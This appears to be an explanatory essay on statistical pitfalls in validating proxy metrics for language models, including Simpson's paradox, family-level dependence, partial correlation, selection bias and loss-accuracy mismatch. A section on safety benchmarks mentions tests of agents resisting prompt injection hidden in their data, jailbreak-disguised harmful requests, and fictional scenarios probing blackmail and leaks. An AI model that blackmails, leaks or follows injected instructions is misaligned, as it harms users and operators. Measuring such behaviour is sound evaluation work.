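Many African languages have little labelled text, so developers often train a model for a task in one language and use it in another. Trying every source language takes a lot of compute. *Can Embedding Similarity Predict Cross-Lingual Transfer?* (Idris, Mitra and Eiselen, 2026) tested proxies that need no training run. One of the best was the cosine gap. The model turns about 1,000 sentences and their translations into vectors. The gap is the average cosine between a sentence and its own translation, minus the average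 cosine over all pairings of sentences from the two languages. A large gap means the model places translations much closer together than unrelated sentences.

The target metric was the F-score for named entity recognition in the new language. Twelve languages make 132 ordered pairs of source and target language, and three models make 396 points, each representing one language pair in one model.

| Points | ρ | Average cosine gap | Average F-score |
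|---|---|---|---|
| All 396 | −0.18 | | |
| AfriBERTa (132) | 0.60 | 0.035 | 0.35 |
| AfroXLM-R (132) | 0.37 | 0.010 | 0.55 |
| Serengeti (132) | 0.51 | 0.004 | 0.52 |

Within every model, a larger gap goes with a higher F-score, but in the pooled data the relation is weakly negative. This is Simpson's paradox. *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (2025) describes a textbook medical case, in which a drug seems to help patients overall but harms them within each age group, because age affects both who takes the drug and who recovers.

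The averages in the table explain the reversal. For groups of equal size,

covariance over all points = average covariance within groups + covariance of the group averages

The same identity holds for ranks, which Spearman's rho uses. The first term is positive here. The second compares each model with the overall averages, which are 0.016 for the gap and 0.47 for the F-score. AfriBERTa is 0.019 above average on the gap and 0.12 below on the F-score, while the other two models are below average on the gap and above on the F-score. Each model therefore contributes a negative amount to the second term, which outweighs the first. The gap probably has a different scale in each model. If all of a model's vectors point in similar directions, nearly every pair of sentences has a high cosine, so the gap can only be small.

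A team that has settled on a model and wants a source language should use the figure for that model. A team choosing between models should use the averages, where the gap favours AfriBERTa even though it has the lowest F-score. Three averages are too few to establish a negative relation, but they give no reason to choose a model by its gap. The pooled −0.18 mixes comparisons within and between models in proportions that depend on which models the researchers included, so it is of little use for either decision.

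Even the within-model figures don't quite match the first decision, because the team is choosing among 11 sources for one target language, while each ρ covers 12 targets. F-scores were 25–27% higher for target languages that the model had seen in its original training, so part of the 0.60 may come from predicting which targets are easy. Idris and colleagues therefore also ranked the 11 sources separately for each target. The source with the largest gap was the best one for 50% of targets with AfriBERTa, 33% with Serengeti and 25% with AfroXLM-R, against 9% by chance.

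Pooling can also hide an effect without reversing it. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) examines whether reducing a language model's bias on one attribute worsens its bias on others. The pooled results showed no damage, but separating ambiguous from unambiguous contexts revealed significant damage in the ambiguous ones for physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability.

### Models from one family are not independent points

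The cosine gap is the same in both directions, so the 132 language pairs have only 66 distinct proxy values, all from 12 languages. A standard p-value is calculated as if the 132 pairs were independent. Models from one family are also not independent, because they share much of their architecture and training text and tend to have similar scores on both measures.

The effective sample size is the number of independent points that would give as much information as the actual ones. For n models in families of m,

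n_eff = n / [1 + (m − 1)c]

For estimating an average score, c is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between families. For testing whether two measures are correlated, c is the product of their intraclass correlations.

With 20 models in four families of five and an intraclass correlation of 0.8 on both measures, c = 0.64 and the effective sample size is n_eff = 20 / 3.56 = 5.6. The standard error of a weak correlation rises from 0.23 to about 0.47, so an observed correlation of 0.5 is only about one standard error from zero. n_eff would be 20 if models in the same family were no more alike than models from different families, and 4 if they were identical. Biologists face the same problem with related species, and *Phylogenetic effective sample size* (2015) notes that n species can count as fewer than n observations, in extreme cases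 as one.

How similar sibling models are depends on which score is compared. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) studies developers who test many private variants of a model and publish only the best. In its example scenarios, 27 related variants gave as much opportunity for a lucky score as 5 to 19 independent ones. Yang and Chen also measured how strongly errors on shared test questions were correlated across five variants of one Qwen model. The correlation was 0.90 over all questions pooled, but 0.46 on the average of two benchmarks that a leaderboard would rank by. The smaller benchmark contributed 91% of the random error in that average because it had only 1,319 questions, compared with 14,042 in the larger one. When Yang and Chen resampled whole subjects in the larger benchmark instead of single questions, the correlation on the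 average rose to 0.92. A team should therefore estimate c from the same scores that it correlates.

A crude way to keep one model family from dominating a correlation is to average each family into one point. Li, Liu and Yuen (2026), in *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate*, had three copies of a language model answer a question and then discuss it. Sometimes the discussion turned a correct majority into a wrong one, which they call a collapse. Their proxy was how often a model changed its answer when they confronted it with counterarguments before any debate. Across 14 models, the proxy correlated with the collapse rate at ρ = 0.86. Because six of the 14 were Qwen models, they also averaged the models within each of the seven families, which gave ρ = 0.89.

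Averaging by family makes Qwen count once instead of six times, but it also removes relations within families from the data. Qwen's six models have collapse rates from 5% to 48%, which average to 25%. The family-level figure shows only that the proxy ranks families, so it is weak support for using the proxy to choose between two Qwen models.

A hierarchical model uses all the data points and estimates one correlation between families and another within them. *Computational Typology* (2025) applies this method to human languages, which also come in families, to relate the position of affixes to another trait. The correlation between families was clearly positive, with a 95% interval of 0.49 to 0.86. Within families, the estimate was 0.50, but the interval was −0.67 to 0.98. A single pooled correlation would have hidden that nearly all the evidence came from differences between families.

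### Partial correlation

Idris and colleagues controlled for the model by stratifying, that is, by computing the correlation separately in each group. This works when there are a few groups with many points in each. A factor such as size has a different value for almost every model, so there are no groups to use. Partial correlation handles such a factor in three steps:

1. Fit a line that predicts the proxy x from the factor z, and keep the residuals, the part of each score that the line does not predict.
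2. Do the same for the target y.
3. Correlate the two sets of residuals.

The result equals

r(xy·z) = (r_xy − r_xz · r_yz) / √[(1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²)]

If size correlates at 0.8 with both proxy and target, and the proxy and target have no other connection, they will correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The partial correlation controlling for size is 0, because size accounts for the whole relation. Size can also hide a relation. If it correlates at 0.6 with the proxy and −0.6 with the target, and the proxy and target do not correlate at all, the partial correlation is 0.36 / 0.64 = 0.56. Applying the same steps to ranks gives a partial Spearman correlation.

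In the debate study, the obvious confounder is ability, since weak models may both change their answers easily and lose correct majorities. Over the seven families, accuracy before the debate correlated with the collapse rate at −0.82. Li, Liu and Yuen report a partial correlation of 0.77 after controlling for it, which implies a correlation of −0.714 between the proxy and accuracy:

(0.893 − 0.714 × 0.821) / √[(1 − 0.714²)(1 − 0.821²)] = 0.307 / 0.400 = 0.77

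The coefficient fell only from 0.89 to 0.77, but the p-value rose from 0.012 to 0.088 because there are only seven families. Another of their checks makes the proxy look less useful. The proxy and accuracy rank 26 of the 91 pairs of models differently. Collapse rates agreed with the proxy on 14 of these pairs and with accuracy on 11, with one tie. Accuracy requires no further queries once the models have given their first answers, while the proxy requires eight more per question.

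A partial correlation removes a confounder only to the extent that the control measures it. Suppose ability correlates at 0.8 with both the proxy and the target and is the only reason they correlate, and the control correlates at 0.8 with true ability. The proxy and target then correlate at 0.64 with each other, and the control correlates at 0.64 with each of them. The partial correlation is (0.64 − 0.41) / (1 − 0.41) = 0.39, although it would be zero if the control measured ability perfectly. Parameter count is an imperfect control of this kind, and developers often do not disclose it. *PADMÉ* (2026) compares 25 language models as judges of other models' work, but ten have no published parameter count, so any control for size covers only 15.

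### Changing one training setting at a time

Researchers who train their own models can control for the settings when they design the experiment. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) did this for image classifiers in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*. They varied seven settings, such as depth, width and learning rate, with three values each, which makes 3⁷ = 2,187 networks. The target was the generalization gap, a network's error on new images minus its error on the training images. The proxies were more than 40 complexity measures, numbers computed from a trained network that should be lower when the gap is lower.

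A plain Kendall's tau over all the networks can reward a measure that merely registers one influential setting. Jiang and colleagues therefore computed an averaged coefficient:

1. Take three networks that differ only in depth and agree on the other six settings. Compute tau between the measure and the gap over these three.
2. Repeat for all 729 combinations of the other six settings. The average tau is ψ(depth).
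3. Compute ψ in the same way for each of the other settings.
4. Average the seven values to get Ψ.

To illustrate the difference, they considered a measure that captures depth perfectly and ranks networks of equal depth at random. Its plain tau is 0.362, which would suggest a moderately useful proxy, but its Ψ is 0.11. Two-thirds of all pairs of networks differ in depth, and ordering about 77% of those correctly is enough to reach a tau of 0.362. Depth is one of seven equally weighted parts of Ψ, and the measure scores about zero on the other six.

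Ψ is also an average, so it can be positive even when a measure fails for one hyperparameter. One measure, the inverse of the margin by which a network prefers the right answer, had ψ = 0.76 for depth and −0.59 for dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. Its Ψ was 0.12. A team that plans to tune dropout needs the separate ψ values. Later researchers looked at the worst setting instead of the average.

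Among the word-vector studies, Chiu and colleagues varied only the context window, so their correlations correspond to a single ψ computed from one group of nine. The 60 sets in the study by Rogers and colleagues can be divided into 12 groups whose members differ only in length, 20 whose members differ only in algorithm, or 15 whose members differ only in context. Computing tau within each group and averaging it over each kind of group would show whether similarity scores track anything besides length.

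A high Ψ still doesn't show that a measure adds information beyond the settings. Jiang and colleagues also ranked networks by conventional expectations, such as that a higher learning rate gives a smaller gap. Taken one setting at a time, these expectations scored 0.65 for batch size, 0.97 for dropout, 0.73 for learning rate, 0.91 for depth, −0.06 for the training algorithm, 0.74 for weight decay and 0.17 for width. A measure that just added up the expected ranks would have the same seven values of ψ, so its Ψ would be 0.59. One of the best measures in the study, which tests how much a network's parameters can change before its errors increase, had a Ψ of 0.52.

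### Does the proxy add anything to what the team already knows?

A proxy's incremental validity is how much it improves prediction of the target once known factors are accounted for. Idris and colleagues compared the cosine gap with genetic distance, which is how far apart two languages are in the family tree and needs no computation. For named entities, the gap was the stronger predictor with AfriBERTa (absolute correlations of 0.60 against 0.27) and the weaker predictor with AfroXLM-R (0.37 against 0.43). These separate correlations can't show whether the gap contains information that genetic distance lacks. That would require putting both into one regression, which nobody did.

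Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Gold vs. Translation*, ran such a regression on a common shortcut in testing language models. Developers often machine-translate MMLU, a large English collection of multiple-choice questions on school and professional subjects, and treat the translation as a test of ability in the other language. Thellmann and colleagues used the translated test as the proxy and tests written in the language itself as the target. They made seven such pairings across Swedish, Danish, Norwegian, Estonian and Lithuanian, and ran 29 models on each.

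The procedure for one pairing goes as follows:

1. For each model, record the native score y, the translated MMLU score x, the logarithm of the number of parameters s, and the score b on Belebele, a reading test in the same language. The last two are the controls.
2. Fit the baseline regression, y = a₀ + a₁s + a₂b, and compute R², the share of the variance in y that it explains.
3. Fit the extended regression, y = a₀ + a₁s + a₂b + βx, with all coefficients estimated afresh. The rise in R² is ΔR².
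4. Test whether the rise is larger than chance would produce, with F = ΔR² / [(1 − R²_extended) / (n − 4)], where n = 29 and 4 is the number of fitted coefficients.
5. Bootstrap the models 5,000 times to get a 95% interval for β.
6. Remove each of the 17 model families in turn and refit.

For Skolprov, a set of Swedish university entrance and medical licensing exams, the baseline R² was 0.856 and the extended R² was 0.984. So ΔR² = 0.128 and F = 0.128 / (0.016 / 25) = 200, far above the 4.2 needed for significance at the 5% level. The estimate of β was 1.06, so if two models have the same size and reading score, the one that scores one point higher on translated MMLU tends to score about one point higher on the Swedish exams.

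Thellmann and colleagues call an effect robust if the F-test is significant, the interval for β excludes zero, and β stays positive and significant in all 17 refits. A marginal effect passes the F-test but fails one of the other conditions. A null effect fails the F-test and has an interval that contains zero.

| Native test | τ with proxy | Baseline R² | ΔR² | Partial r | Refits passed | Result |
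|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skolprov (Swedish exams) | 0.89 | 0.856 | 0.128 | 0.94 | 17 | robust |
| INCLUDE (Lithuanian exams) | 0.87 | 0.890 | 0.076 | 0.83 | 17 | robust |
| NRK-Quiz (Norwegian quiz) | 0.85 | 0.934 | 0.041 | 0.79 | 17 | robust |
| Exam-ET (Estonian school exams) | 0.88 | 0.954 | 0.024 | 0.73 | 17 | robust |
| INCLUDE (Estonian exams) | 0.72 | 0.818 | 0.059 | 0.57 | 16 | marginal |
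| Danish citizenship tests | 0.82 | 0.951 | 0.009 | 0.43 | 14 | marginal |
| SwedishFacts | 0.51 | 0.353 | 0.035 | 0.23 | 0 | null |

ΔR² alone would put these in a misleading order. It is larger for SwedishFacts than for Exam-ET, but the baseline for SwedishFacts leaves 65% of the variance unexplained, and the proxy accounts for only a twentieth of that. For Exam-ET, the baseline leaves under 5%, and the proxy accounts for about half. The partial correlation takes this into account, since

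(partial r)² = ΔR² / (1 − R²_baseline)

For Skolprov, 0.128 / 0.144 = 0.89, and its square root is 0.94.

The Danish tests show why the raw correlation is not enough. Translated MMLU ranks the models almost as well on these tests as on the Norwegian quiz (tau of 0.82 against 0.85), but model size and reading score already predict nearly all of the Danish result. The proxy adds little beyond them, and its contribution is no longer statistically significant when the Cohere, Llama or Qwen models are left out.

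Thellmann and colleagues explain the pattern by overlap in content. Swedish licensing exams cover medicine and science, as MMLU does, while SwedishFacts covers Swedish people and events. That is plausible, but SwedishFacts is also the only one of the seven without multiple-choice answers, so the format may be responsible. Local content is also not always a problem, because the Norwegian quiz is mostly about Norway and its effect was robust.

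The controls are also imperfect. Parameter count is a rough guide to ability, particularly for models that use only part of their parameters for each word, such as one in the study that uses 3 billion of its 30 billion. Translated MMLU might therefore seem to add information only because it measures general ability better than size does. To check this, Thellmann and colleagues added each model's English MMLU score as a third control. ΔR² for Skolprov fell only from 0.128 to 0.105. The Danish effect became stronger, and the p-value for SwedishFacts fell from 0.24 to 0.09, so whether an effect looks marginal or robust depends partly on the choice of controls.

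The refits show whether any single family produces a result, but they don't make models from the same family independent. The F-test still treats all 29 models as independent, and the bootstrap resamples individual models rather than whole families. This matters little for Skolprov, where the effect is very large, but it could matter a good deal for the Danish tests, where p = 0.027.

### Safety benchmarks that rise with general capability

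Developers use safety benchmarks as proxies for how safely a model will behave. If the score rises whenever a model becomes more capable, a developer can report progress on safety without having worked on it. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) named this practice in *Safetywashing*. They combined scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning into one measure of general capability and correlated it with safety benchmark scores across dozens of models. According to their summary, *the bitter lesson for ai safety research*, about half of the benchmarks correlated highly with capability.

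A high correlation between a proxy and general capability is not always a problem. In a comment on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a co-author noted that the slope matters too. If scores differ little between weak and strong models, improving general capability adds few points, even if the correlation is high, and targeted safety work could add many more.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, treated the question as one of incremental validity. They ran up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 on benchmarks for agents, which are models that act through software tools. InjecAgent tests whether an agent resists instructions an attacker has hidden in its data, and AgentHarm tests whether it carries out harmful tasks. In R-Judge, a model labels records of agent behaviour as safe or unsafe, and its specificity is the share of safe records it labels correctly.

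The targets were success at customer service tasks, avoidance of blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, and refusal of harmful requests disguised by jailbreak prompts. The control was the average score on two knowledge tests. The table gives raw Spearman correlations for capability and partial Spearman correlations for the safety scores.

| Predictor | Task success | Avoiding blackmail and leaks | Resisting jailbreaks |
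|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (raw) | 0.60 | −0.44 | 0.08 |
| R-Judge specificity | −0.09 | 0.37 | −0.11 |
| InjecAgent | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| AgentHarm | −0.23 | 0.13 | 0.72 |

Capability predicted task success but had no consistent relationship with safety, so general capability did not account for every safety result among these models. With about 20 models, the study could reliably detect only partial correlations of about 0.62 or more, so the 0.72 between AgentHarm and the jailbreak test is the one clear result. Wang and colleagues resampled whole developers instead of single models, because models from the same developer may be similar, and the interval was 0.17 to 0.97. AgentHarm and the jailbreak test both score compliance with harmful requests, so their correlation shows that two tests of the same behaviour agree and is weak evidence about safety in general.

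The correlation of −0.44 is less secure. When Wang and colleagues added newer models, the correlation across 40 models was −0.16. Among models from the same developer, it averaged −0.14. Models with similar capability differed in safety depending on the developer, which suggests that a developer's training choices affect safety in ways the knowledge tests do not capture.

A benchmark's correlation with general capability also depends on how it scores answers. R-Judge's headline F-score correlated at 0.76 with MMLU, but its specificity correlated at only 0.16. The F-score credits models for catching unsafe records but not directly for recognising safe ones. A program that labels everything unsafe gets an F-score of 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models.

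### When a control removes real signal

Controlling for a factor is appropriate when the factor is a nuisance, but it can mislead when the proxy predicts the target through that factor. Suppose a cheap test measures general ability very well, and that ability is what makes the application work. The test might correlate at 0.95 with a measure of ability, and both might correlate at 0.80 with performance on the application. The partial correlation between the test and application performance, controlling for ability, is then (0.80 − 0.76) / (0.31 × 0.60) = 0.21. The test adds little for a team that already has the measure of ability, but it is an excellent proxy for a team that lacks one, and that team would be wrong to reject it because of the 0.21.

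Controlling for other factors can remove all the variation in a proxy. Jiang and colleagues wanted to separate measures that influence the generalization gap from measures that merely respond to the same settings, so they tested whether a measure still carried information about the gap once the settings were known. They conditioned on at most two of the seven settings at a time, because all seven together determine the network and leave no variation. For the nine sets of vectors from Chiu and colleagues, one control is enough to remove the variation. SimLex-999 ranks the sets exactly by window size, so a partial rank correlation that controls for window size comes out as 0/0.

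For safety, capability can be part of the outcome itself. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) gives the example of GPT-5, which is better than GPT-2 by ordinary standards but may be less safe, because it could help somebody design a weapon and GPT-2 could not. Controlling for capability is right when testing whether a developer's safety work succeeded, which requires comparing equally capable models, but wrong when estimating how much harm a model could do. A related complication is that AgentHarm gives an agent credit for safety when it attempts a harmful task and fails. Among the 18 models that completed three of the benchmarks, Llama-3.1-8B had the highest AgentHarm score, 0.89, and was one of the weakest on knowledge tests.

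Controlling for a result of the two measures, instead of a cause, can create a correlation between them. This is Berkson's paradox, and it may explain the negative correlation between competition mathematics and story reasoning among well-known models, since a model can become well known by doing well on either. Controlling for a model's popularity or overall leaderboard rank risks the same error. Size, family and training text are safer controls because they are fixed before anyone measures the proxy or the target.

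## Testing the proxy on models, tasks and settings it was not chosen on

Researchers can control only for confounders they have thought of and measured, but they can also test a proxy directly on models, tasks or settings that were not used to choose it. This test matters most when they picked the proxy as the best of many candidates, because part of its measured correlation is then due to chance.

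### Why the best of many proxies looks better than it is

A measured correlation is the true correlation plus random error. If researchers try a single proxy, the error is as likely to lower the correlation as to raise it. If they try 80 and keep the one with the highest correlation, they tend to keep one whose error raised it, which is called selection bias.

The table shows the size of the effect when every candidate proxy has a true correlation of zero with the target. It gives the average correlation of the best candidate, assuming the candidates are independent.

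| Candidates tried | 18 models | 100 models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 0.37 | 0.15 |
| 80 | 0.56 | 0.24 |

Real candidates usually overlap because researchers build them from the same components, so 80 of them behave like a smaller number of independent ones. But some choices never appear in a list of candidates, such as which texts to compute the proxy on or which models to leave out. These choices also add to the bias if researchers made them by looking at the correlation.

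Choosing the proxy on one part of the data and scoring it on another avoids the inflated score that comes from doing both on the same data. A confidence interval for the best-scoring proxy doesn't correct this, because it is centred on the inflated score.

### Holding out whole tasks, families and languages

The data held out for scoring a proxy must differ from the data used to choose it in the same way that the team's later cases will. A random split usually doesn't achieve this. Suppose a team chooses among proxies using the 132 language pairs from the study of African languages by Idris and colleagues, and holds out 26 pairs at random. It may then score a proxy on transfer from language A to language B after choosing it on transfer from B to A, which has the same cosine gap. Nearly every language in the held-out pairs will also appear in the pairs used for choosing, so a proxy that works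 only for these 12 languages could pass.

To simulate new languages, the team has to set aside whole languages. If it sets aside four of the 12, the other eight make 56 pairs for choosing the proxy and the four make 12 pairs for scoring it. The team leaves out the remaining 64 pairs, which mix the two groups. This discards almost half of the data and makes the score noisier, but the score now measures how well the proxy works on languages that were not used to choose it.

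The same goes for models and tasks. If one Qwen model is in the part for choosing and its sibling is in the part for scoring, the proxy hasn't faced a new family. The full procedure is:

1. List all the candidates, including variants of how to compute each one.
2. Decide what will be new when the team uses the proxy, such as the task, the model family or the language.
3. Set aside one whole group of that kind and choose the best proxy on the rest.
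4. Score that proxy only on the group set aside.
5. Repeat until every group has had its turn, and record every score.
6. Choose the final proxy on all the data.

The scores from step 4 measure how well the selection method works, since different rounds may pick different proxies. They tend to slightly underestimate how well the final proxy works, because the team chooses it with more data. If the proxy will be used on a new task and a new model family together, the team should hold out both at once.

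### Eighty proxies, 18 models and six benchmarks

Patel and colleagues, whose proxies measure how well a model predicts worked solutions, used part of this procedure. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it gives a probability to every possible next token. Patel and colleagues computed ten statistics at every token of a solution, such as whether the expert's token was among the model's five most likely ones, or how widely the model spread its probability. They averaged each statistic over the solution in eight ways, for example with more weight on rare tokens or on positions where the model was uncertain. If mₜ is the statistic at position t and wₜ is its weight, the proxy is

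Φ = Σ wₜmₜ / Σ wₜ

Combining ten statistics with eight weightings gives 80 proxies. The target was the accuracy of 18 reasoning models on six benchmarks: two in competition mathematics, one in programming, and three in science and other academic subjects.

Patel and colleagues held out two of the six benchmarks in each of the 15 possible ways. Each time, they chose a proxy on the other four benchmarks, using a random 60% of the models (about 11), and then computed Spearman's rho on the two held-out benchmarks. They repeated this with 20 random draws of models. They did the same for the best weighted sum of three proxies and for a learned ranking, which fits a weight for each of the 80 proxies so that the better model in a pair gets the higher score.

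| Proxy | ρ with all scores visible | ρ on held-out benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on general web text | | 0.36 |
| rBridge | | 0.33 |
| Best single proxy | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Best sum of three proxies | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Learned ranking | | 0.81 |

Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. rBridge, a proxy from *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* (2025), weights the loss on a worked solution by the expert model's probabilities. Neither was chosen from a set of candidates, so neither needs a correction for selection bias.

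The best single proxy scores 0.08 lower on new benchmarks, and the sum of three scores 0.10 lower. The search for the sum covered 82,160 sets of three proxies, each with many possible weights, so it had more chances to find one that scored well by luck. Selection bias explains only part of the drop. Choosing with four benchmarks and 11 models is also harder than choosing with six benchmarks and 18 models, and may produce a worse proxy. A single proxy chosen on all the data would probably score between 0.54 and 0.62 on a new benchmark of a similar kind.

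The number of benchmarks used to choose the proxy matters a good deal. With three benchmarks held out and half of the models used for choosing, the learned ranking reached 0.74. With only one benchmark, the results fell to between 0.36 and 0.70, depending on the share of models used.

The benchmarks were new in this test, but most of the models were not. Patel and colleagues computed rho over all 18 models, including the 11 that they had used to choose the proxy. Of the 153 pairs of models, 55 contained two models used to choose the proxy, and only 21 contained two new ones. This overlap favours the learned ranking in particular. A large model that beats a small one on four benchmarks will probably beat it on the other two, so the learned ranking can often order such a pair correctly by repeating the order it has already learned.

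The models are also related. Nine of the 18 build on the Qwen3 base model, so any draw of 11 includes at least two of them, and Qwen3 is never a new family in the test. One of the three models that wrote the worked solutions was a Qwen3 model, and its text may be easier for the other Qwen3 models to predict for reasons unrelated to ability. Leaving out the whole Qwen3 family would show whether this matters.

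Some of the held-out benchmarks also closely resemble ones used to choose the proxy. In four of the five splits that held out one of the two competition mathematics benchmarks, the other was used for choosing. Patel and colleagues also made two decisions that applied to every split, so the held-out scores don't account for them. They used only the last 1,000 tokens of each solution because this worked better than the whole text, and they left out a 14-billion-parameter model whose benchmark results were erratic.

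The baselines also leave out a useful comparison. A team that knows how 11 models score on four benchmarks could rank those models by average score and use that ranking for the fifth benchmark. Without this baseline, the table can't show how much the learned ranking adds for models the team has already tested. The proxy would be most useful for the other seven models, but the published figures combine the two groups.

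These problems probably don't fully explain the learned ranking's lead over loss, a rho of 0.81 against 0.36. But the 0.81 was measured on a new benchmark of a familiar kind, with mostly familiar models. The published standard deviation of 0.04 covers only the variation from randomly drawing models. With one benchmark and 18 independent models, the confidence interval around a rho of 0.81 would be about 0.50 to 0.94.

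### Ranking 25 training corpora

Proxies are commonly used to choose training text, because a full-size training run is too expensive to repeat for each candidate corpus (collection of text). Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) built *DataDecide*, a testbed in which the right answer is known. They trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on each of 25 corpora, with three random starts per size. The target for each corpus was the average accuracy of its three 1-billion-parameter models on ten multiple-choice benchmarks. They needed to average the three because accuracy could vary between random starts with a standard deviation of up to 2 points.

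They scored each proxy by pair accuracy, which they call decision accuracy, over the 300 pairs that 25 corpora make.

Ranking the corpora by the accuracy of 150-million-parameter models put about 80% of the pairs in the right order. Every model trained on 100 tokens per parameter, so the computation needed for training grows with the square of model size, and a 150-million-parameter model needs about 2% as much as a one-billion-parameter model. Magnusson and colleagues also tried eight ways of fitting a curve to several small sizes and extrapolating it, but none gave better decisions for the same amount of computation.

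The average over ten benchmarks hides large differences between them. Small models predicted the ranking on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, with about a hundred-thousandth of the computation. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, predictions were better than guessing only when they came from partly trained copies of the target models themselves. Magnusson and colleagues attribute these differences partly to reliability, since scores on some benchmarks vary little between corpora compared with the noise between runs.

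For small models, the probability assigned to the correct answer was often a better proxy than accuracy. Small models almost never solve the programming problems in HumanEval and MBPP, so their accuracy on these tests does not distinguish the corpora. Replacing accuracy with the probability of the correct answer raised pair accuracy from chance to 80%. On two mathematics tests, the replacement helped only when Magnusson and colleagues also used the probability as the target. That target is easier to predict, but a team that cares about correct answers would need evidence that it tracks accuracy.

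Patel and colleagues tried all 80 proxies in their experiment on training text, which used the same 25 corpora. The best one was the share of positions where the expert's token was among the model's top five, with more weight on frequent tokens. It ordered more than 85% of the pairs correctly using models of only 4 million parameters. They apparently chose it with the target ranking in view, so the 85% is comparable to the 0.62 in their first experiment, not the 0.54.

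Luck can't explain the whole result, because the best of 80 independent useless proxies would put only about 67% of the pairs in the right order. But luck could explain part of the lead over rBridge, which was not picked from a set of candidates. A stricter test would choose the proxy on some corpora and score it on others. It would have to set aside whole groups of related corpora, because more than half of the 25 are versions or mixtures of two collections, Dolma 1.7 and DCLM-Baseline.

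The results also show that a team can't assume the best formula for one decision will work for another. Top-five accuracy on frequent tokens was the best proxy for ranking corpora, but it has a negative weight in the sum of three proxies that best fitted the six reasoning benchmarks. That weight corrects for agreement on easy tokens, so it doesn't mean that the statistic's own correlation was negative. Similarly, rBridge had been the best method for ranking the 25 corpora but reached only 0.33 when ranking models from different families.

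### When training loss stops tracking ability

Every language model comes with a proxy, its loss. Loss is the average of −log p over the tokens of a text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Perplexity is the exponential of loss, so the two rank models identically. Selection bias is not a concern because researchers do not have to search for this proxy, but the relation between loss and performance in applications can still change from one setting to another.

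*Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2022) provided early evidence of this. The researchers generated artificial text from known rules so that they could calculate the lowest possible loss, which was 3.196 for one set of rules. They trained models to fill in missing words, then trained a simple classifier on each model's internal representation of a sentence.

| Model | Loss | Accuracy on task A | Accuracy on task B |
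|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 3.204 | 89.9 | 49.2 |
| Training that also aimed to harm later tasks | 3.206 | 83.1 | 42.3 |
| Table of the exact probabilities | 3.196 | 71.2 | 39.7 |

The table of exact probabilities has a perfect loss and the worst accuracy. Loss depends only on the probabilities that a model outputs, while the classifier uses the model's internal representation, and many different representations can lead to the same output. Among models with almost the same loss, larger ones also scored 2.0 to 6.9 points higher, depending on the type of text. These experiments show that loss and accuracy can disagree, but they don't measure how often this happens. The text was artificial, the loss was close to its minimum, which models trained on real text do not reach, and one method was designed to do harm.

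Results on real text are more favourable to loss, with an important condition. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, compared more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. They plotted each model's loss on general text against its loss on the correct answers of benchmark questions. The points followed a curve of the form

L_test ≈ K (L_text − E_text)^κ + E_test

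where the two E terms are the lowest losses that training on that corpus could reach, and K and κ are constants fitted to the data. Changing the model's size or its training settings barely moved the curve. Even switching from the common transformer design to Mamba, a very different kind of network, had little effect. Changing the training corpus moved it a lot. If two models trained on the same corpus have the same loss, they should therefore do about equally well on the benchmarks. If they trained on different corpora, equal loss says much less.

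This seems to conflict with what Liu and colleagues found about size, but the two studies measured different things. Liu and colleagues trained classifiers on models that had nearly reached the minimum loss, while Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured how well ordinary models predicted the correct answers without further training. Loss on the correct answers is itself a proxy for accuracy. One of the Mamba models never did better than guessing on ARC Challenge, the harder companion to ARC Easy, although its loss followed the curve.

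Accuracy is harder to predict. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had forecast accuracy from loss. Such a forecast is one kind of scaling law, a formula for how results change as models or their training grow. Accuracy improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of the tasks (39%). On the others it was noisy, stayed flat, jumped suddenly, rose and then fell, or got worse as loss improved. On those tasks, a team has little reason to trust that a curve fitted to small models will hold for larger ones.

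The choice of text for measuring loss can also change the conclusion. Comparing models trained on different corpora requires measuring their loss on a common text. On CoQA, a set of questions about passages, models trained on the RedPajama corpus seemed to improve faster than models trained on the C4 corpus when the common text came from C4. The order reversed when the common text was computer code.

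The relationship between loss and accuracy also depends on the details of the experiment. On a set of common-sense questions, accuracy rose and fell irregularly with loss in one group of models but followed a clean curve in another, where the researchers had used a different number of answer choices, among other differences. BoolQ showed no trend in the second group, which Lourie, Hu and Cho attribute to range restriction, because the models' losses on it covered only a narrow range.

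Small models can also mislead because nobody has tuned them well. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, trained models with 4 to 34 million parameters under many combinations of training settings. They fitted the usual formula for loss,

L(p, d) = ε + ζ/p^ι + η/d^κ

where p is the number of parameters, d is the amount of training text, ε is the loss that remains however large both become, and the other symbols are fitted constants. With 4 or 16 combinations of settings per size, they saw no reliable pattern. With 64 it was visible but imprecise, and only with 256 did the formula predict the loss of larger models accurately. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the combinations came close to the best loss, against 28.1% at 134 million. If a team tries a few settings on a small model and concludes that one design is worse than another, it may only have found worse settings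 for it.

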